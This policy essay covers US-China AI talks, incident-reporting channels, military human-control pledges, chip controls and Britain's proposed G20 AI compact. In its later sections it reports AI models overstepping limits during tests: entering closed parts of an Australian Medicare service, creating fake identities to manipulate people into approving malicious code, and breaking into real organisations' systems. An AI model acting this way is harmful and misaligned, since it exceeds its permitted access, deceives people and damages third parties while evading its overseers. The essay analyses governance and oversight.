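Many governments have built their AI policies through regional bodies. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes a Cambridge study of APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers examined 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. They compared each policy's purpose with the method the forum chose to achieve it, looking for the kind of functional equivalence that Turbov described.

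On fairness, for example, Asia-Pacific countries let companies test products under supervision, South-East Asian countries require safeguards in algorithms, and the African Union wants datasets that represent its people. The researchers also found that the pandemic compressed about a decade of policy development into two or three years, because the forums used AI for an urgent problem and then made what worked permanent policy.

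APEC and the G20 encourage companies to move data across borders, while ASEAN and the African Union put more weight on controlling it so that they can build their own AI industries. Rules written for large companies can miss much of the population. About 117 million people in ASEAN countries work in the informal economy, where few have a lawyer to explain an AI regulation.

Official documents cannot prove that different methods produce equal results. A representative dataset might help a bank's AI assess African borrowers more accurately, but it would not stop the bank from using the system unfairly. The sample is also less independent of the great powers than the study's title suggests, because the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20. ASEAN and the African Union are better evidence of what other countries want.

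ASEAN may find it harder to keep working with the United States, China and India at once if its members choose different groups. By August, seven members had joined WAICO, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines had not.

### What research partnerships measure

Countries can also move closer to the United States or China through science. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.2 million that cited them. For each year, it counted how often researchers in every pair of countries wrote papers together or cited each other.

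These counts can mislead because countries with many researchers work with almost everyone. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's joint papers and only 5% of Italy's. The researchers therefore estimated how many papers each pair would share if countries chose their partners at random but kept roughly the same totals. They measured the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the actual and the random result. If chance would give two countries 100 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 10, and they wrote 125, their z-score would be 2.5. They counted a score above 2 as a significant tie.

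Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. Their joint papers had increased since 2000, though by less than the growth of their research would predict.

| Trend from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | Germany, UK |
| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
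| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The table shows the direction of change, not which partner a country works with most. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it in 2021. These trends also do not predict diplomacy very well. India stayed out of WAICO, and Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica. The data stop before ChatGPT appeared and leave out research that companies keep secret.

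Gallo and colleagues suggest that countries close to both powers can keep knowledge moving between them and help prevent their rules from diverging. That is plausible, since a Japanese or French laboratory can compare tests with partners on both sides. But the study measured papers and citations, and did not test whether countries with more joint research adopt more compatible laws.

### Divided work or forum shopping

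There is a reasonable case for having several forums. The UN panel can assess evidence while WAICO trains officials and Pax Silica works on chips, and none of them has to wait for 193 governments to agree. One expert in the July discussion compared the UN's best role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

| Forum | Who takes part | Main work in 2026 |
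|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assessing evidence, without recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discussion |
| WAICO | 37 states, including China | Training and access to technology |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the US and EU | Supply chains |
| G20 ministers | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Principles for innovation policy |

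Sceptics say governments go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want. The behaviour of the two largest powers supports this view. The United States sent an adviser to Geneva, but put much more effort into Pax Silica, which it leads, and the G20, which it chaired. China praises the UN while building an organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Each wants a different body to lead on technical standards, so the forums' roles overlap.

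Smaller countries were probably choosing forums for their benefits, such as training from China or secure supplies from the United States, rather than for light obligations, since no forum required much of its members. A country that joined WAICO for training places or Pax Silica for chips had therefore not necessarily accepted Chinese or American rules.

Some of the most important work still had no suitable forum. At their June summit in Évian, France, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but China is not a G7 member. The G20 and the UN include both China and the United States, yet neither produced a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. The experts who met in July doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond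 when an open-weight model causes an incident.

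## The United States and China agree to talk, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again about AI under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the world's two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue.

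The United States and China did reach one understanding in that time. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments announced this in their own summaries of the meeting and set up no way to check it, though Werbach calls it a signed agreement. It was probably easy for both to accept, since neither leader wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. Even so, it was unusual for China, which had suspended arms control talks with the United States four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

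The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the advice behind it. If an AI system warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, a human would still decide whether to fire back, but would have almost no time to check the warning. Human control is worth much less when the person in control lacks the time or evidence to question such a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

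### Three meetings in 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks by agreeing that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Relations were otherwise poor. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Kratsios had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

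Distrust can be a reason to talk. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China can use the talks in the same way, so both governments have reason to attend but to reveal very little. Later that month, Beijing said it was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, 2026, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*).

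By September AI safety had become a prominent political issue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. China's foreign ministry objected, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

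On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. Their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

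Putting AI under the trade talks makes the dialogue less likely to lapse as it did after Geneva, because trade officials already meet regularly and report to their leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it, and either side could ask for chips in return for co-operation on safety. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends instead that technical experts exchange information regularly and that any talks on export controls proceed separately.

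Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he called on the two countries to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

Trump has said he is reluctant because he wants to preserve American leadership. He made a similar argument when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His position leaves room for an incident channel, because warning China about an accident does not slow an American company down the way a rule requiring it to delay a model would.

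Xi's calls for human control are hard to compare with this, because he has not said publicly what limits China would accept on its own developers. A government that is behind in AI also risks less by proposing restraint, since any slowdown would give it time to catch up.

### The September texts

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* includes both the White House text and the version on the Chinese government's website.

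| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are similar enough to show that the two sides had negotiated the wording. The dates differ only slightly, but a meeting in October would have satisfied the American version and not the Chinese one. Both texts say only that the governments agreed to establish a channel, and in November Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were setting up.

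The two governments also disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China kept writing "AI". Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*). The difference is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. A Chinese official who received an urgent notice of an "SI incident" might take the term in its usual sense and think the incident was much more serious than a chatbot malfunction.

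Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, was more ambitious than either text. In an interview summarised in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he said the two countries should jointly install "guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race. An incident channel is neither a guardrail nor a brake, because governments use it only to learn that something has already gone wrong in the other country.

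*China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but an AI accident that looks like an attack could involve both. For example, if a runaway agent disabled a naval supply system, the AI officials might know it was an accident while the admirals were preparing to respond.

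### The November agenda

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York what he expected from the next stage of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports three aims:

- exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release;
- keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- setting up a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents.

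China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects, so what Washington wanted to discuss is clearer than what Beijing had accepted.

Testing is a sensible place to start, even though Chinese assessments focus on content and American ones on dangerous abilities. In ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. They have some reason to ask, since the country has no federal law regulating such models.

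Governments could share testing methods without sharing the results. For example, an American expert could explain how to test whether a model hides its abilities without saying which models do. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges of this kind, though he warns that distrust could slow even these. Some methods are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for instance, has to describe what a successful attack involves.

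The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held the session there or treated the summit as part of the dialogue. A separate session has not been confirmed.

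### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent announced the main result on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

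- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, and the drones then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the third version because a human launched it. It violates the first because choosing targets is a military decision, and the drones make it without a human. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. Armed forces that want autonomous weapons would find the third version easy to accept and the first very hard.

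"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer counts as involved even if they only press a button whenever the computer recommends it. But the Shenzhen understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, and conventional forces are where armies are adding autonomy.

The public account of this understanding comes from Bessent. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control is consistent with it, but that was a general remark about the technology, not a promise about military operations. It is unclear whether the Chinese government has confirmed the agreement in Bessent's terms. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

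Compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were clear. A drone controlled by a person can look identical from outside to one that controls itself, and an army can switch a drone between the two by changing its software. The understanding may still affect how each country's commanders write their procedures, but neither government could rely on it in a war.

### What an incident channel needs

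Some commentators have compared the planned channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed the following June to install a direct link, which opened in August 1963. Despite its nickname, the link used teleprinters, because leaders could read and translate a written message carefully.

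The link proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, not to join the war. Soviet forces could then check his account against what they saw.

An AI channel would have a similar job. Suppose the computers at a Chinese port stop working, and investigators trace the attack to servers that an American AI company has rented. It could be an American cyberattack or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. To prevent this, a channel would need five things.

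The first is a threshold for sending a message. If it is too low, operators receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too high, the first notice arrives after the damage. The governments could base the threshold on effects, such as a model breaking into critical infrastructure in the other country, so that officials would not have to agree on the model's goal.

Beyond a link between ministries, each side also needs staff who are on duty at all hours, understand the technology and can reach someone with the authority to act. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

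A standard message format saves time and prevents mistakes in translation. For an AI incident, it might include the time, the affected systems, the model's developer, whether the model is still running and what the developer has done to stop it. The convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a good precedent. It lists the facts a country must report, including the time, place and likely cause of a release of radiation. China and the United States have both joined it.

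The receiving government then needs a way to check the message. In the port example, the Americans could send the internet addresses the agent used and digital fingerprints of its files (short codes computed from their contents). Chinese investigators could compare these with their own records. A match would confirm which system carried out the attack, but not that nobody had ordered it, because a government that had launched the attack on purpose could send the same data. The message would be more believable if the agent had also damaged American computers or if the developer had stopped it at once.

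Finally, the two sides need to agree in advance on how to respond to a warning. The sender might promise to shut down the model and preserve its records, and the receiver might promise not to retaliate for a day while it checks. Without this agreement, sending an honest warning could be dangerous because the sender would be admitting responsibility.

| What a channel needs | Washington and Moscow | Washington and Beijing, as made public |
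|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None at first; a 1971 agreement listed nuclear accidents to report | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Staff | Operators from 1963; dedicated centres from 1988 | Not specified |
| Message format | Written messages; standard forms from 1988 | Not specified |
| Way to check | Encrypted link, tested every hour; radar and satellites for some events | Not specified |
| Agreed response | From 1971, a duty to make an errant weapon harmless | Not specified |

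By mid-November 2026 the public knew the purpose of the AI channel but almost nothing about how it would work. The two governments may have settled more in private, since secrecy about staff and procedures would be normal. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened eight years before they agreed on which accidents to report, so the AI channel could open without a defined threshold too. But the hotline connected national leaders, who could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency, while technical officials will wait for permission unless they have a rule that defines one.

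### Which incidents reach the channel

Several researchers have proposed designs for U.S.-China talks on AI. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Their main model is the talks on safety at sea that American and Chinese naval and air officers have held since 1998. Those talks have survived a great deal, but they show how fragile such arrangements are. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The risk of a collision was unusually high at the time, but the talks did not resume until April 2024.

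logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which officials would keep in working order by exchanging routine technical information. It would cover accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals, while governments would deal with clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. This avoids the subjects on which the two sides are least likely to be honest. The difficulty is that nobody may know in the first few hours whether an attack came from a state. The channel would have to accept reports before anyone had settled the question.

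Bessent described the alerts as covering serious incidents that involve a country's own models. This leaves out the important case in which the other country learns of the incident first. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Americans will know before the Chinese do and will need to ask them for help with the model, so a useful channel has to let each government ask questions as well as send warnings.

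Governments can also pass on only what companies tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public, during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. Information Age later reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. If the service had been Chinese, even with a perfect channel to Beijing, the US government could not have warned China that summer unless OpenAI had told it about the breach. US state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

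China's cybersecurity reporting rules should allow its government to learn quickly when a foreign model causes damage in China, but the government learns little from them about what a Chinese model is doing to networks abroad. Both the American and Chinese governments are therefore better able to notice harm at home than to give each other the warnings they most need.

### Competition over chips

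The two governments continued to compete while they talked. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to comply with them. Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip.

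On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind.

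Bessent sees no contradiction in this. He argues that a rule about humans in military operations has nothing to do with competition, and that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. His first argument has merit, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline open while they built thousands of warheads.

US export controls on chips make wider agreement harder. China says they unfairly constrain its companies, and Xie warned against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI. Beijing would see an American proposal to limit large training runs as another attempt to keep China behind. But the controls also give Washington something to trade. It could offer better chips in return for inspections, though American officials who think chips are the source of the US lead would probably oppose this.

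### Obstacles to a binding agreement

A binding limit on frontier AI would have to deal with the American lead. If both governments banned models more capable than the best American one, Chinese companies could catch up and the lead would disappear. A limit that preserved the lead would require China to accept second place permanently. Neither government has an obvious reason to choose the version the other prefers, unless both believe that developing more capable models is too dangerous for anyone.

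The second obstacle is inspectors' access to AI companies. American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, because the White House accuses China of stealing their technology. Chatham House says that China cannot let outsiders examine its companies' model weights, but that may be too strong, since China gave way on audit inspections in 2022 when its companies risked losing their American listings.

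Inspectors might also be able to check a model without access to its weights. Foreign experts could run agreed tests on the model in a guarded room and leave with only the scores. This would protect the model from theft, but it would reveal some of the model's abilities, and the experts could not be sure that the developer used the same model elsewhere.

Large training runs are easier to detect than the models they produce. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. They would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. A government could look for a site of that size by watching power lines, cooling equipment and chip deliveries.

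It would be much harder to prove what the chips were doing. The same data centre can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and a developer could spread a training run across several sites. A trained model is also easy to hide. DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a single portable drive. Verification is therefore most likely to work for limits on very large training runs and least likely to work for promises about how armies or spies use finished models.

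Werbach points out that many of frontier AI's dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws for a cyberattack or persuading people to become informants, also have military or intelligence value. He doubts that either the US or the Chinese government would give them up. The two governments have a stronger shared interest in preventing models from acting against their developers' wishes, because an army gains nothing from a weapon that it cannot control.

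Brookings would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until regular exchanges have restored a minimum level of trust. That is realistic about the two governments, but building trust can take years. The American and Soviet governments took 24 years to get from the hotline to a treaty with extensive inspections on each other's soil, and frontier AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

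### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House argues that a substantive and durable system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. This fits the history of the hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed to build eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Chernobyl led states to agree even faster on a binding duty to report nuclear accidents, although the Soviet government had at first kept the disaster secret.

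Rivals have sometimes reached agreements without a catastrophe first. American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other, and there were several collisions. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and their navies met every year to review incidents. Small accidents were enough to produce the agreement because both navies were tired of the risk and neither had to give up any ships.

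A crisis can also make cooperation worse. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the United States and China spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it. Governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States took no part. If an AI model caused a disaster, each country might blame the other's developers and try even harder to build more advanced AI first.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 offer a limited test. Besides the breach in Australia, an Anthropic model created fake identities during a British government test and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Public alarm grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned about the race to superintelligence.

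The incidents did not prompt the dialogue, which Trump and Xi had agreed to in May, before the breach in Australia. The incidents may have helped to produce the incident channel, which American and Chinese officials discussed within weeks of the disclosures. The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Neither the channel nor the Accord is binding. The Shenzhen understanding came later and dealt with military operations, which the summer's incidents had not involved.

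Chatham House could fairly reply that none of this was a real crisis, since Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor. But the claim is then difficult to disprove, because its supporters can dismiss any serious accident that produces no durable rules as not serious enough. The events of 2026 support only a narrower version, that governments will talk and promise to exchange warnings without a disaster, but have not yet accepted binding limits after minor incidents.

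The 1972 naval agreement is probably the better guide to what the United States and China could do next. Rules for warning each other and for keeping test agents out of each other's networks would not reduce the American lead or require access to model weights. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

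## Britain's proposal for a global agreement, September to December 2026

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the leaders' summit that opens in Miami on 14 December 2026. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He is aiming for the next leaders' summit, which will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

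Burnham first offered to broker a deal in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly in New York. He said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of AISI's expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said he would assure Donald Trump, whom he was about to meet for the first time as prime minister, that Britain's approach would be measured. In his speech to the Assembly, he argued that elected governments should make the basic decisions about AI (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Burnham*).

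To broker an agreement, Britain needs the trust of both sides, and Beijing may reasonably doubt its neutrality. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham called Britain America's closest ally in the same speech, and that his visit also produced plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States. AISI is a stronger reason to listen to Britain, since it has tested more frontier models than almost any other public body. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with both powers, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow.

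### The letter from AISI

Burnham set out the proposal in more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's two directors had written the day before. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people taking part.

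The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also said there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Nobody can yet show that control will work, though this doesn't prove that it will fail. The lack of evidence is a good reason for more testing, but a weaker reason for any particular limit.

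AISI's measurements support the claim about speed. AISI had previously found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the doubling time was under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. In a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long at the eight-month rate and about 5.3 times as long at a five-month rate. The models that leaders discuss in Manchester could therefore be far more capable than the ones Burnham had in mind when he proposed the compact.

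*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures that its models write more than 80% of the code added to its codebase and that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. People still lead most of this work, but the share is changing quickly. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

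Burnham also had a more immediate reason for concern. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

### What the four guardrails would require

The Prime Minister's Office has published only about a line on each of the four guardrails, and no government has agreed to any text. This table therefore lists the duties each guardrail would probably require in practice.

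| Guardrail | What a signatory might have to do | Who could check | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in | Make developers monitor their models and keep the means to stop them | Experts with access inside the company | EU Code on loss of control; US state rules on internal use |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Define an incident, set a deadline and choose an office to receive reports | The office, by comparing reports with other evidence | EU Code; California and New York laws |
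| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Give testers or auditors a legal right of access | A public institute or an outside auditor | EU AI Office's powers; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| AI is a force for good and out of reach of bad actors | Require protection against misuse and theft, and support useful research | Testers, for the protections only | EU and US state rules on misuse and security |

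Human control is the hardest guardrail to define. Ginns and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as a system proposing, making, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. If a model designs a new training method, tests it overnight and writes a summary, and an engineer approves the change in the morning after reading one page, the definition doesn't apply because a person took part. But the engineer may not have understood what changed. A useful rule would have to specify how much the person must know and how long they have to decide. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson addresses the related questions of how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

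Some campaigners want to go beyond requiring human control and restrict recursive self-improvement itself. AI Safety Connect and two other groups issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) during the General Assembly, urging governments to limit it. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026) called for companies to start doing so immediately. The British guardrail leaves open whether a developer could automate all its research as long as somebody could switch the system off.

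Governments could agree on incident reporting sooner, because they have several laws to copy. They would still need to choose a definition of an incident. California's definition would exclude most break-ins by AI agents, while the EU's Code covers serious break-ins. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

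Independent checks would be awkward for Britain to propose, because it would be asking other countries to adopt a power that it lacks itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A signatory could fulfil this guardrail only if it could require access when a company refused.

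The last guardrail requires that AI be a force for good and that models be kept away from criminals. The first part can't be verified, and a government could meet it by funding medical research. The second is more specific, but open-weight models make it difficult to achieve. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, have cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a closed American model becomes capable of attacking a hospital and its developers restrict access to it, criminals may be able to download a similar model about half a year later.

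### Standards that companies could apply first

Britain wants to start with technical standards and reach a formal agreement later. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of POLITICO's reporting, describes consensus on standards for developing advanced AI as Britain's first task in the G20. Companies could apply most of these standards without waiting for legislation. AISI is due to publish details before the Miami summit, so other governments will have at most two weeks to study them.

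The largest developers had already begun to discuss limits. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On 12 September its head, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan for the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, had argued against the idea two days earlier. The companies wanted government to make the slowdown apply to everyone, but neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

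Slowing the whole industry would require a common threshold. In Seoul each company chose its own, so a company could gain an advantage by setting a lax one.

Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. A limit on a single overall score would be simple, but a company could stay below it while making its model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. Tests for particular abilities would make this harder, and AISI already runs such tests on cyber tasks. The results would depend on how the tester set up the tests, and companies would have to give the tester access, but the limit would apply to the abilities that worry governments.

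It is harder to know whether companies would keep to a voluntary limit. Slowing down is expensive, and Digital Journal's *Tech firms hit by AI slowdown call with Fed expected to hike* (2026) reported that technology shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's proposal, though investors were also expecting interest rates to rise. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic, which had asked for a slowdown, of hurrying towards what it had warned about. Anthropic might answer that it can't slow down alone, but any other company could give the same reason for not slowing down.

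Even in the first stage, governments could verify the test results, so that each company knew whether its rivals were keeping to the limit. They might also have to permit the agreement, because competition law in many countries restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. The American government would have to take part, because it has authority over the companies that agreed in September, but no treaty would be needed.

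### A British law before or after the compact

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, however, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risks, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Burnham has accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

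There is a fair case for waiting. Britain is a small market for frontier developers, so a developer that disliked a new British law could delay its products there, as Meta did in the EU. AISI might also lose some of the goodwill it depends on. A law that Parliament passed in 2027 might not fit the standards that the G20 agreed at the end of that year, leaving companies with one more set of definitions.

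But if the G20 agreed in November 2027 and Parliament then spent a year on a bill, developers would have no duties under it until about the end of 2028. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and another two years passed before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Burnham himself says the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act.

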